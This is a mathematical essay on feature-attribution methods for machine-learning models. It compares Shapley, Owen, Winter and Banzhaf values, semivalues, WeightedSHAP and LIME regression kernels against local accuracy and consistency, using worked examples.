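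To fix this, they use generalized additive models, which add up separate functions of single features and so contain no product terms. Features can still repeat one another's information in such a model, but a causal order does what its users expect in that case. They prove that the method behaves properly with these models under certain conditions. However, the models are less flexible and may predict less well.

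When a model predicts a cause from its effects, a feature's attribution can also depend on whether an intermediate feature is included. Suppose a disease causes inflammation, inflammation causes fever, and the model estimates the probability of disease. The causal order puts inflammation before fever. If fever is uninformative once inflammation is known, its attribution is 0, but if inflammation is dropped from the inputs, fever gets credit. *cc-Shapley* (2026) identifies this problem in a modified version of asymmetric Shapley values, although that version was the only alternative the paper reviewed that handled its opening example correctly.

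None of these cases violates local accuracy or consistency. They concern whether the chosen weights fit the question, which neither property determines.

### Owen values

Outside knowledge can also come as groups of features instead of an order. Suppose features 1 and 2 record two aspects of one medical test, and feature 3 records a separate test. In the term 3·x1·x2·x3, the Shapley value gives 1 to each feature, so the first test gets twice as much credit as the second only because it is recorded as two features.

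The Owen value avoids this by treating groups as units. The groups arrive in random order, and the members of each group arrive together, in random order among themselves. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, feature 3 can't come between the other two, which leaves four of the six orders:

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
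| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 |

Splitting the model into terms gives the same numbers. Each product is divided equally among the groups it involves, and each group's share is then divided equally among its features that appear in the product. The term 2·x1·x2 involves one group and gives 1 each to features 1 and 2. The term 3·x1·x2·x3 gives 1.5 to feature 3 and 0.75 each to features 1 and 2.

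The Owen value satisfies local accuracy and consistency because it is an average over orders with fixed weights. It violates symmetry, since the last term is symmetric in all three features but feature 3 gets twice as much of it as either of the others. It does satisfy two weaker conditions: interchangeable features in the same group get the same attribution, and interchangeable groups get the same total.

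In *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005) proved a uniqueness theorem much like Young's. For given groups, the Owen value is the only rule that satisfies these conditions, is locally accurate, and makes each feature's attribution depend only on its own marginal contributions. So if one replaces symmetry with its grouped version, Lundberg and Lee's argument for the Shapley value supports the Owen value instead.

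According to the SHAP library's documentation, PartitionExplainer works recursively through a hierarchy of features and "results in the Owen values from game theory". This is correct for three features. If the hierarchy joins features 1 and 2 before adding feature 3, the definition gives (2.75, 1.75, 1.5) for the example model with a baseline of zeros.

With more features, the hierarchy usually has groups inside groups, and the name is less accurate. A contributor to the library pointed out on GitHub that the explainer computes the Winter value, an extension of the Owen value to nested groups. The library's notebook *Simple California Demo 2.0* uses "Owen" for values based on groups and "recursive Owen" or "Winter" for values based on nested groups.

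The Owen and Winter values can differ, as they do for the product x1·x2·x3·x4. If the outer groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the Owen value gives 1/2 to feature 4 and 1/6 to each of the others. If features 1 and 2 also form a group inside the first one, the Winter value gives 1/2 to feature 4, 1/4 to feature 3, and 1/8 each to features 1 and 2. Both are random-order values, so both satisfy local accuracy and consistency.

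Grouping also saves computation. According to the documentation, the exact running time grows with the square of the number of features when the hierarchy is balanced. That makes the method attractive for images. *ShapBPT*, by Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, describes the Owen formula as widely used in that setting and builds its hierarchies from the data.

A hierarchy built from the image alone is compatible with consistency, because two models compared on the same image would use the same groups. Groups that depend on the model can violate consistency. Suppose an analyst groups the two features whose product has the largest coefficient. In the example model, these are features 1 and 2, and feature 3 gets 1.5. In the model x1 + x1·x3 + 3·x1·x2·x3, they are features 1 and 3, and feature 3 gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. Feature 3's attribution is lower in the second model, although its marginal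 contribution is higher by 1 when it is added to feature 1 or to features 1 and 2 together, and is the same in all other cases.

### All the linear methods

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, worked out which linear rules are random-order values, and Besner (2019), in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, restates the theorem. A linear rule that satisfies local accuracy and gives null features zero is a random-order value if and only if it is monotonic. A rule is monotonic if it never gives a negative attribution to a feature that never lowers the output when added, whichever features are already there.

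Consistency is a different condition, but it implies this one for rules that give null features zero. In a model that always outputs 0, every feature is null and gets 0. If adding a feature never lowers another model's output, all of that model's marginal contributions are at least as large, so by consistency none of its attributions can be below 0. Weber's theorem therefore implies that, among linear methods that give null features zero, those with both local accuracy and consistency are exactly the random-order values.

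Frye and colleagues cite Weber's work for a stronger claim, that asymmetric Shapley values are the only rules satisfying efficiency, linearity and zero attribution for null features. This claim omits the monotonicity condition. The rule with weights 2 and −1 satisfies all three conditions, but it gives feature 2 an attribution of −1 in the example model. No average with non-negative weights could do that, because adding a feature never lowers that model's output. The 2017 paper makes a similar mistake.

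### Methods that are not linear

Fisher left open whether every method with both properties is a weighted average over orders. The answer is no, and with two features a little algebra gives the complete list. Let

s = v(12) − v(1) − v(2),

the part of the output that comes from the features' interaction. Feature 1's marginal contributions are v(1) and v(1) + s, while feature 2's are v(2) and v(2) + s. By consistency, φ1 can depend on v(1) and s but not separately on v(2), and φ2 can depend on v(2) and s but not separately on v(1). Local accuracy requires φ1 + φ2 = v(1) + v(2) + s, which rearranges to

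φ1 − v(1) = v(2) + s − φ2.

The left side doesn't depend on v(2) and the right side doesn't depend on v(1), so both must be a function of s alone. Call it g(s). Then

φ1 = v(1) + g(s) and φ2 = v(2) + s − g(s).

Such a rule is consistent exactly when g(s) never falls as s rises and never rises by more than s does. Linear rules that assign zero to null features have g(s) = λ·s, where λ is the weight on the order 2, 1. But a consistent rule need not be linear. For example, g(s) = max(s, 0) gives the interaction to feature 1 when it is positive and to feature 2 when it is negative.

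This rule satisfies both local accuracy and consistency. The attributions add up to the total because feature 2 gets whatever feature 1 does not. Feature 1's attribution, v(1) + max(s, 0), is the larger of its two marginal contributions, and feature 2's is the smaller of its two. So if neither of a feature's marginal contributions falls, its attribution cannot fall either.

The models x1 + x2 + x1·x2 and x1 + x2 − x1·x2 show how the rules differ. At input (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, v(1) = v(2) = 1 in both models, but s is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

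| Method | g(s) | Attributions when s = 1 | Attributions when s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | s/2 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Fixed order 1, 2 | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Fixed order 2, 1 | s | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Larger for 1, smaller for 2 | max(s, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Besner's example | s/2 if s ≥ 0, otherwise s/3 | (1.5, 1.5) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Shapley value plus constants | s/2 + 5 | (6.5, −3.5) | (5.5, −4.5) |

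Every row satisfies local accuracy and consistency. The two features are interchangeable in both models, but only the Shapley value gives them equal attributions in both. In general, symmetry requires g(s) = s − g(s), so g(s) = s/2, which is Young's theorem for two features.

The last row is the rule with added constants from the discussion of Young's proof. Requiring zero for null features excludes this rule, because if feature 1 is null, then v(1) = 0 and s = 0, so the requirement forces g(0) = 0. Missingness doesn't exclude it, since both features are present. The rules in the fourth and fifth rows give null features zero but aren't linear, so that requirement alone doesn't restore linearity.

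The rule in the fourth row also uses the model to choose between the two fixed orders, as did the rule that always added the most valuable remaining feature, which violated consistency. But the fourth-row rule switches orders at s = 0, where both give the same attributions, so the attributions don't jump. The other rule switches when v(2) overtakes v(1), where the two orders can give different attributions.

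### Khmelnitskaya's withdrawn theorem

*Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) already presented the rule in the fourth row, with the two features' roles exchanged, as an exception for the two-player case. With three or more players, its main theorem would have extended Weber's result to non-linear rules, leaving only the random-order values.

Khmelnitskaya (2009) withdrew that theorem in an erratum. The counterexample was a rule from her own paper. She had presented it there as violating one of the theorem's conditions, that a player's payoff depend only on that player's marginal contributions, but the rule satisfies this condition.

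For three features, the rule mixes the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2. The weight on the first order is

r = 1/2 + arctan(D)/π, where D = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) + v(1).

D measures how features 2 and 3 interact when feature 1 is present. It equals feature 2's marginal contribution to features 1 and 3 minus its marginal contribution to feature 1 alone, and the same holds with features 2 and 3 swapped. D, and therefore r, can thus be computed from either feature's marginal contributions. In the example model, D = 3 and r is about 0.90, so the attributions are about (1, 2.31, 2.69), which add up to 6. Although the weights change with the model, the rule is consistent because the part of D assigned to either feature never falls as D rises and never rises by more than D does.

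The simpler two-feature rule extends to three features in the same way. It always gives feature 1 its marginal contribution to the empty set, feature 2 the larger of its marginal contributions to {1} and {1, 3}, and feature 3 the smaller of its marginal contributions to {1} and {1, 2}. For the example model, the attributions are (1, 5, 0). The same construction works for more features if all but the last two are added in a fixed order.

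Recovering the random-order values without assuming linearity therefore requires a further condition. Besner proposes one that, roughly, fixes the ratio in which two features share any change in the value they produce jointly. His example in the table violates this condition because the features split a positive interaction equally but a negative one in the ratio 1 to 2. The erratum does not affect the 2005 theorem on Owen values, because Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya proved it separately, using the grouped symmetry conditions.

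### The Weber and Harsanyi sets

In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) encourage practitioners to choose from two families of locally accurate methods. The Weber set consists of random-order values, which average over feature orders, while the Harsanyi set comes from dividing up a model's terms.

The Harsanyi dividend d(T) of a set of features T is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. This is the coefficient of T in the breakdown into unanimity games. The example model's dividends are 1 for {1}, 2 for {1, 2} and 3 for {1, 2, 3}, and 0 for every other set. A Harsanyi allocation divides each dividend among the members of its set:

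φi = Σ λi(T)·d(T),

where the sum runs over the sets T that contain i. The shares λi(T) are non-negative and add up to one within each set. Equal shares give the Shapley value. Local accuracy always holds, because the dividends add up to v(all features) and the shares distribute each one completely.

Every random-order value is a Harsanyi allocation. Feature i's share of the dividend of T, λi(T), is the total weight of the orders in which i comes last among the members of T, since the dividend is added when the last member arrives. If feature 1 comes last among 1, 2 and 3, it also comes last among 1 and 2, so its share of the larger set's dividend can't exceed its share of the smaller set's. Harsanyi allocations need not meet this restriction, and with three or more features they include some that no weights on the orders can produce.

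Take one that gives the dividend of {1, 2} to feature 1 and the dividend of {1, 2, 3} to feature 2. The example model's attributions are then (3, 3, 0). Now change the model to

x1 + 3·x1·x2 + 2·x1·x2·x3.

Feature 2's marginal contribution to feature 1 rises from 2 to 3. Its marginal contribution to features 1 and 3 together is still 5, and its other marginal contributions are still 0. However, the dividend it receives falls from 3 to 2, so the attributions become (4, 2, 0). They add up to 6 in both models, but feature 2's attribution falls, which violates consistency.

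With fixed shares, every Harsanyi allocation outside the Weber set violates consistency. Such allocations are linear, satisfy local accuracy and give null features zero, and the only consistent rules with these properties are the random-order values. Besner claims that they satisfy a weaker condition, that a feature's attribution can't fall if just one of its marginal contributions rises and the rest stay the same. The pair of models above contradicts this, since only feature 2's marginal contribution to feature 1 changed. However, raising one dividend while the others stay the same never lowers the attribution of a feature that shares in it.

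Il Idrissi and colleagues would not regard the loss of consistency as decisive. They argue that local accuracy is the critical property because it ties the attributions to the quantity being explained, while the other axioms concern only how to summarize the coalition values. They are right that no summary can repair badly chosen coalition values, but consistency still matters to someone who compares explanations before and after retraining a model. An attribution that falls while the feature's contributions rise would mislead that person even if the coalition values were well chosen.

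They also point to cases where other allocations do better than the Shapley value. One example divides the variance of a model's output among three features. The model adds X1 and X2 and ignores X3, which has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. The Shapley values are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16, so X3 gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. A proportional rule gives shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which also add up to 1 but correctly show that the model ignores X3.

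*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule, the proportional Shapley value, to attribute the width and endpoints of prediction intervals to features. The rule divides each dividend in proportion to what the features are worth alone, so the shares depend on the model and the rule violates consistency. For x1 + x2 + x1·x2, features 1 and 2 are each worth 1 alone, and each gets 1.5. If the coefficient of x1 rises to 3, feature 2's marginal contributions don't change, but its share of the interaction falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and its attribution falls to 1.25. The paper recommends also computing the ordinary Shapley values and looking more closely at cases where the two rankings disagree.

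## Leave-one-out, Banzhaf values and LIME

The proportional Shapley value satisfies local accuracy but violates consistency. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf values are consistent, but their attributions need not add up to the prediction. LIME can violate either property or both, depending on its settings.

Leave-one-out removes one feature from the full input and records how far the output falls:

φi = v(all features) − v(all features except i).

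In the example model, removing feature 1 lowers the output from 6 to 0, removing feature 2 lowers it to 1, and removing feature 3 lowers it to 3. The attributions are therefore (6, 5, 3), which add up to 14. This total exceeds the output of 6 because the term 3·x1·x2·x3 becomes zero when any of the three features is removed, so its 3 units count three times. Similarly, the 2 units of 2·x1·x2 count twice.

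The total can also be too low. The model x1 + x2 − x1·x2 outputs 1 if either feature is present, so when both are present, removing just one changes nothing. Leave-one-out gives (0, 0) and leaves the whole output unexplained. These values correctly measure the effect of removing one feature, but they can't be read as shares of the prediction.

Leave-one-out, like the fixed-order rule, is consistent because φi is feature i's marginal contribution to the same set in every model. For leave-one-out, that set is all the other features.

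It also satisfies symmetry but doesn't return the Shapley values, so by Young's theorem it has to violate local accuracy.

### Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value is a feature's average marginal contribution to all sets of the other features, with every set weighted equally:

φi = (1/2^(M−1)) · Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S without i and M is the number of features. According to *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), Banzhaf introduced it to analyse voting power.

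In the example model, feature 1 adds 1 to the empty set, 3 to feature 2, 1 to feature 3 and 6 to both, for an average of 2.75. Feature 2 adds 0 to the empty set, 2 to feature 1, 0 to feature 3 and 5 to both, for an average of 1.75. Feature 3 adds 3 to the other two together and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. The attributions add up to 5.25, 0.75 less than the output.

Banzhaf values are consistent for the same reason as Shapley values: both average a feature's marginal contributions with fixed, non-negative weights.

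The missing 0.75 is a quarter of the 3 units in the example model's last term, which is a product of three features. In a product of k features, each feature adds something only when the other k − 1 are present, which is true of one in 2^(k−1) sets. The Banzhaf values of the k features therefore add up to k/2^(k−1) of the product, which is all of it for one or two features, three quarters for three, and half for four. If a model has no interactions among more than two features, its Banzhaf values equal its Shapley values and add up correctly. But for a product of ten features that outputs 1, they add up to only about 0.02.

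With ten features, the Banzhaf value puts 82% of its weight on marginal contributions to sets of three to six other features, while the Shapley value puts 40% there. The Shapley value gives much more weight to what a feature adds when almost none or almost all of the other features are present.

### Correcting the total

The Banzhaf values can be rescaled to satisfy local accuracy. For the example model, the scaling factor is 6/5.25, which gives (3.14, 2.00, 0.86). The rescaled values still satisfy symmetry and differ from the Shapley values, so by Young's theorem the rescaled rule violates consistency. Adding 10·x2 to the model shows the violation.

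| Model | Banzhaf values | Factor | Rescaled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | (2.75, 1.75, 0.75) | 1.143 | (3.14, 2.00, 0.86) |
| Example model + 10·x2 | (2.75, 11.75, 0.75) | 1.049 | (2.89, 12.33, 0.79) |

The new term doesn't change any of feature 1's marginal contributions, so feature 1's Banzhaf value stays at 2.75. But its rescaled value falls from 3.14 to 2.89 because the rescaling factor depends on the whole model.

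Rescaling also breaks linearity. The term 10·x2 alone gets (0, 10, 0), but adding that to the first row doesn't give the second. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) describes the same problem for another index, where normalization restores local accuracy but breaks additivity. Sometimes no scaling factor restores local accuracy. The model −3·x1 + 4·x1·x2·x3 outputs 1 at the input (1,1,1), but its Banzhaf values are (−2, 1, 1), which add up to 0 however they are scaled.

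Adding the same amount to every attribution to make up the shortfall gives the Shapley values for every three-feature model, but it can fail with four features. The example model is 0.75 short, so each feature gets another 0.25, for a result of (3, 2, 1). The rule works for three features because the shortfall comes only from the three-way product, whose features are interchangeable. If the example model had a fourth input that its formula never used, that input would get a quarter of the shortfall, about 0.19. In a model that always outputs 0, the same input would get 0, although its marginal contributions are the same in both models, so the rule violates consistency.

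### Semivalues

Leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value are all semivalues. A semivalue is calculated by averaging a feature's marginal contributions separately for each size of set it can join, then taking a weighted average of those averages. The weights are non-negative, add up to one, and are the same for every feature and model. For the example model, the averages by size are as follows.

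| Feature | Joining no others | Joining one other | Joining both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the last column. The Banzhaf value uses weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, because one set contains neither of the other features, two contain one of them, and one contains both. The Shapley value uses 1/3 for each column.

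Every semivalue is consistent, by the same argument as for the Banzhaf value, and satisfies symmetry, since the weights depend only on the size of the set. But as *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes, the Shapley value is the only locally accurate semivalue.

A short calculation proves this for three features with column weights a, b and c. In the product x1·x2·x3, each feature adds 1 only when it joins both others, so the three attributions add up to 3c, and local accuracy requires c = 1/3. In the product x1·x2, feature 1 adds 1 when it joins feature 2 alone, which is half of the middle column, or when it joins both others. Features 1 and 2 therefore each get b/2 + c, and local accuracy requires b + 2c = 1. This gives b = 1/3 and leaves 1/3 for a.

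Random-order values, by contrast, keep local accuracy and consistency but can give up symmetry. The Shapley value is the only rule in both families.

### WeightedSHAP

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue that local accuracy is not essential to feature attribution. People often use attributions only to rank features, and multiplying every attribution by the same positive number changes the total but not the ranking. Among semivalues, local accuracy also requires equal weights on all set sizes. If some sizes are more informative than others, equal weights give them too little influence.

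To compare rankings, Kwon and Zou order the features by the absolute size of their attributions and reveal them one at a time, starting with the largest. At each step they measure the distance between the actual prediction and the expected prediction given the revealed features. Their error score is the sum of these distances, and lower is better.

One of their test cases is a linear model, f = 1.5·x1 + x2, whose features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = −2, the prediction is −0.5. The expected prediction is 2.1 given only x1 and −3.8 given only x2. The Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so feature 2 ranks first. But revealing feature 1 first leaves a smaller error (2.6) than revealing feature 2 first (3.3), so the Shapley ranking is wrong by this measure.

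Whether it is wrong depends on what one means by influence. Feature 2 moves the expected prediction further from the baseline of 0, and in the direction of the actual output. But under the score, the feature that should rank first is the one that leaves the partial prediction closest to the final one. With two features, leave-one-out always produces the best ranking by this score, because each feature's attribution is, up to sign, the error that remains after revealing only the other feature.

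With more features, leave-one-out is harder to estimate. Kwon and Zou trained a linear model on 100 features with correlation 0.6 and tested it on 100 inputs. Leave-one-out had a mean error score of 1.49, against 1.65 for the Shapley value, but its estimation error was larger, at 9.23 against 6.16. WeightedSHAP, which tries several weightings and keeps the one with the best score, had an error score of 0.77 and an estimation error of 7.90.

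The main experiments used gradient-boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets. The paper reports 13 candidate weightings, although its appendix lists 12. They include leave-one-out, the Shapley value, and others that favour small or large feature sets. WeightedSHAP had lower recovery errors than the Shapley value throughout. On a dataset of airfoil measurements, its top ten features gave a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley ranking did not reach with any number of features. On credit-card fraud data, its top 14 features gave an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect) of 0.995, and the Shapley ranking again stayed below that. Choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds per prediction on the fraud data, after 20.7 seconds estimating the marginal contributions.

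I would give the recovery errors little weight. WeightedSHAP picks its weights to minimize the sum of those errors, and the Shapley value is among the candidates, so WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on that sum, as Kwon and Zou point out. The accuracy results are less circular, but they measure how useful a ranking is for choosing features, which isn't necessarily how faithfully it describes what the model did. Once all the features are known, every ranking gives the same prediction, so if the Shapley curve never reached 0.53, the full set of features must have done worse than WeightedSHAP's top ten. Kwon and Zou had also tripled the number of features in each real dataset by adding noisy combinations of the originals, so there were more irrelevant features to exclude.

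They acknowledge that there is no agreed metric for attributions, and that no single method does well both when features are added and when they are removed. They therefore let users choose the metric.

That flexibility can break consistency, which the paper doesn't discuss. Every semivalue with fixed weights is consistent, but WeightedSHAP chooses its weights after looking at the model and the input. Suppose the candidates are leave-one-out and the Shapley value, and ties go to the Shapley value. Take the model 3·x1 + 4·x2 − 2·x1·x2 at input (1,1) with a baseline of zeros. Both candidates rank feature 2 first, so they tie, and feature 1 gets its Shapley value, 2. Now remove the term 4·x2. The output becomes 1, and the Shapley values, (2, −1), rank feature 1 first by magnitude. Revealing feature 1 gives 3, an error of 2. Leave-one-out gives (1, −2) and ranks feature 2 first, and revealing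 that feature gives 0, an error of 1. WeightedSHAP therefore switches to leave-one-out, and feature 1's attribution falls from 2 to 1, even though its marginal contributions are 3 alone and 1 after feature 2 in both models. An analyst who wants to compare models has to choose the weights beforehand and keep them.

### Later work on rankings

WeightedSHAP needs many model outputs to explain each prediction. In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) trained a neural network to produce the weighted attributions directly. On three image datasets, they measured a classifier's accuracy as they added pixels in order of importance. Their method scored 27% higher on average than FastSHAP, a similar network that estimates ordinary Shapley values. Both took 1.42 seconds to explain 1,000 images. Both methods are approximations, so some of the difference may come from training rather than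 the weights.

Two papers from 2026 question whether changing the weights is enough. Li, Yu and Low (2026) point out in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that earlier experiments found no weighting that was best everywhere. They trace this to linearity, which all semivalues share. A model with N features has 2^N coalition values, and a linear method compresses them into N numbers, so very different models can get the same attributions. For example, x1·x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 both have Shapley and Banzhaf values of (0.5, 0.5) at input (1,1), but feature 1 alone produces 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

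Li and colleagues score a set of features by taking the model's output when only those features are present, subtracting the output when only the others are present, and halving the result. They prove that for any linear attribution method and more than three features, there are two sets for which, in the worst case, no test based on the attributions can identify the higher-scoring set more reliably than random guessing. This result applies to the Shapley value as well as the alternatives, but it doesn't establish how often real models come close to the worst case. Their own method is nonlinear and searches directly for a high-scoring set. They report significantly better rankings for decision trees, both when adding features and when removing them.

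*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-feature example with two sets of coalition values. For each set, the Shapley ranking is the best possible order in which to add the features, but for the sum of the two sets it is the worst. Li, Liu and colleagues found the example by random search and say that there are many others.

They also study the egalitarian least core, a non-linear rule that picks locally accurate attributions so as to limit how far the total for any set of features falls below that set's coalition value. They prove that it satisfies "consistency", by which they mean that adding a feature with a fixed, independent contribution doesn't change the other features' attributions. Young's theorem implies that it isn't consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense, because it is locally accurate and treats interchangeable features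 equally but differs from the Shapley value.

### Speed and numerical stability

Banzhaf values are no easier than Shapley values to compute exactly for an arbitrary model, since both depend on the model's output for every set of features. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes the exact calculation as combinatorial for the whole family of values that includes both. Banzhaf values save computation only when they are estimated or when the model is of a particular type.

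A feature's Banzhaf value is the average of v over the sets that contain the feature, minus the average over the sets that don't. For feature 2 of the example model, these averages are 2.25 and 0.5, so its Banzhaf value is 1.75. One can therefore estimate Banzhaf values by drawing sets at random, including each feature with probability one half, and using every output for every feature. If the draw is {1, 2}, the output of 3 counts toward the "present" averages for features 1 and 2 and the "absent" average for feature 3. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) uses an estimator of this kind. Estimating Shapley values by sampling orders makes less use of each output, because an output is used in the marginal contributions of at most two features, the one just added and the next.

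The regression methods for Shapley values also reuse each output, so this advantage isn't unique. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits a simpler model to the sampled coalition values and derives either kind of attribution from that model. In one example, it uses 2,048 model calls to explain an image-and-text model. With such an approach, the choice between Banzhaf and Shapley values matters less for speed.

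For decision trees, Shapley and Banzhaf values can both be computed exactly in reasonable time, so the debate over which to prefer has been about rounding errors. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) found that these errors could put features in the wrong order under the Shapley value, and that Banzhaf values were much more robust. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) confirmed that the problem could be severe. It found that Linear TreeShap, a fast Shapley algorithm, had errors up to 10^15 times as large as those of a new algorithm. But the new algorithm also computes Shapley values, and Li and colleagues describe it as equally efficient. The instability came from the method of calculation, so it is no longer a strong reason to prefer Banzhaf values.

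For trees, Banzhaf values can still be faster to compute than Shapley values. Linear TreeShap's running time grows with the number of leaves multiplied by the depth of the tree. *TreeGrad-Ranker* gives a procedure that takes time proportional to the number of leaves alone, and its results include weighted Banzhaf values, in which each of the other features is present with some fixed probability. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also notes that Banzhaf values are computationally appealing for trees and often rank features much as Shapley values do. When the rankings agree, the faster method can find the top features with little loss, but its attributions still don't add up as local accuracy requires.

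### LIME as a regression

LIME switches features on and off in many combinations, called masks, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Written in terms of coalition values, and leaving aside an optional penalty that favours simple explanations, it chooses φ0 and the attributions to minimize

Σ π(S) · [v(S) − φ0 − Σ φi]²,

where the outer sum runs over masks, the inner sum runs over the features in S, and π(S) is the weight on that mask. A larger weight makes the fitted model follow the original more closely there.

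LIME lets the user choose the weights, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists several choices that reproduce other methods. Weighting all masks equally gives the Banzhaf values, a result from Hammer and Holzman in 1992. Using only the empty mask and the single-feature masks gives each feature's marginal contribution to the empty set. In the example model, these contributions are (1, 0, 0).

Equal weights give Banzhaf values because the masks are balanced. Feature 2 is present in two of the four masks that contain feature 1, and in two of the four that don't. The features are therefore uncorrelated across the masks, so each regression coefficient is the mean of v with the feature present minus the mean with it absent, which is the Banzhaf value.

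The regression also fits φ0, which is −1.25 for the example model. At the full input, the fitted model therefore gives −1.25 + 5.25 = 4, while the real model gives 6. The explanation of a prediction also depends on the choice of weights.

| Weights on the masks | φ0 | Attributions | Fit at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1.25 | (2.75, 1.75, 0.75) | 4 |
| 3 on the full input, 1 elsewhere | −1.75 | (3.25, 2.25, 1.25) | 5 |
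| Halved for each missing feature | −2.67 | (3.67, 2.67, 1.33) | 5 |
| Almost all on masks missing at most one feature | −8 | (6, 5, 3) | 6 |
| Shapley kernel | 0 | (3, 2, 1) | 6 |

The fourth row is leave-one-out, which uses only the four masks with at most one feature missing. A linear model with four coefficients can match all four outputs exactly. It matches the prediction of 6, but only because φ0 is −8. Local accuracy requires φ0 to equal the real output with no features, which is 0, so the explanation violates local accuracy.

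LIME's default weights fall off exponentially as the mask moves away from the full input, at a rate set by the kernel width. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that a very wide kernel turns LIME into the Banzhaf value and a very narrow one turns it into leave-one-out. Both extremes are consistent, but consistency at the widths in between depends on the weighting formula. If each missing feature multiplies the weight by the same factor, as in the third row, the features stay uncorrelated and the coefficients are weighted Banzhaf values, which are also consistent. Other formulas don't guarantee consistency.

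### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the regression return Shapley values. For a mask with s of M features present, the Shapley kernel is

π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of masks of that size. The formula divides by zero when s is 0 or M, and the weight there counts as infinite. With ten features, a mask with one feature present gets 70 times the weight of a mask with five.

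Van Batenburg proves in full that the method yields Shapley values. The infinite weights force the fitted model to match the original exactly at the two extreme masks, so φ0 equals the output with no features, and the attributions sum to the prediction minus φ0. This sum determines one attribution from the others, which leaves an ordinary regression on the other masks. He solves it and shows that the coefficients on the coalition values are those of the Shapley formula.

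The example model is small enough to do by hand. Local accuracy gives φ0 = 0 and φ3 = 6 − φ1 − φ2. The six remaining masks all have the same weight, 1/3. Substituting for φ3 and setting the two derivatives of the squared error to zero gives

4·φ1 + 2·φ2 = 16 and 2·φ1 + 4·φ2 = 14,

so φ1 = 3, φ2 = 2 and φ3 = 1.

With three features, the Shapley kernel differs from equal weights only at the two extreme masks, which is why adding 0.25 to each Banzhaf value earlier produced the Shapley values. With four features, the middle weights also differ, at 1/4 for masks with one or three features present and 1/8 for masks with two. Equal weights there would give the unused fourth input the unwanted attribution of 0.19.

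Lundberg and Lee report that using the Shapley kernel to estimate all the attributions together by regression requires fewer model outputs than sampling the classical Shapley formula. In their 2016 paper, they also compared the Shapley kernel with LIME's exponential kernel and found that the choice of kernel substantially changed how non-linear effects were credited.

### Weights that violate both properties

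LIME can violate both local accuracy and consistency, even in a simple case. Let v = z1·z2, where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent, and let a third feature have no effect. The full input has a weight of 3 because it is the prediction to be explained, and the other seven masks each have a weight of 1. The regression returns φ0 = −5/16 and attributions of 9/16, 9/16 and 1/16.

| Features present | Weight | v | Fitted value | Error, v minus fit |
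|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | −5/16 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4/16 | −4/16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4/16 | −4/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −4/16 | 4/16 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 13/16 | 3/16 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 5/16 | −5/16 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 5/16 | −5/16 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 14/16 | 2/16 |

This is the best fit if the errors, each multiplied by its weight, sum to zero over all eight masks and also over the four masks that contain any given feature. For feature 3, for example, the sum is 4/16 − 5/16 − 5/16 + 3·(2/16) = 0.

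Local accuracy fails because the fit at the full input is 14/16 instead of 1. Setting φ0 to its correct value of 0 afterwards wouldn't help, since the attributions add up to 19/16.

Feature 3, the null feature, gets 1/16 here, which violates consistency. Its marginal contributions are all zero, just as they are in a model that always outputs 0, so it should get the same attribution in both models. For the model that always outputs 0, the regression fits perfectly with every attribution at 0, so feature 3 should get 0 here too. With equal weights, the fit at the full input would be 0.75. The extra weight on that input pulls the fit up, and because all three features are present there, the regression raises all three coefficients.

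It raises all three attributions to 1/16 above the Banzhaf values of (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the ranking doesn't change. The same holds whenever the other weights depend only on the number of features present. Li and colleagues describe a similar relation for semivalues in general, where each one equals the solution of a weighted regression plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The constant doesn't matter to someone who only wants a ranking, but it will mislead anyone who reads any positive number as evidence that the model uses a feature.

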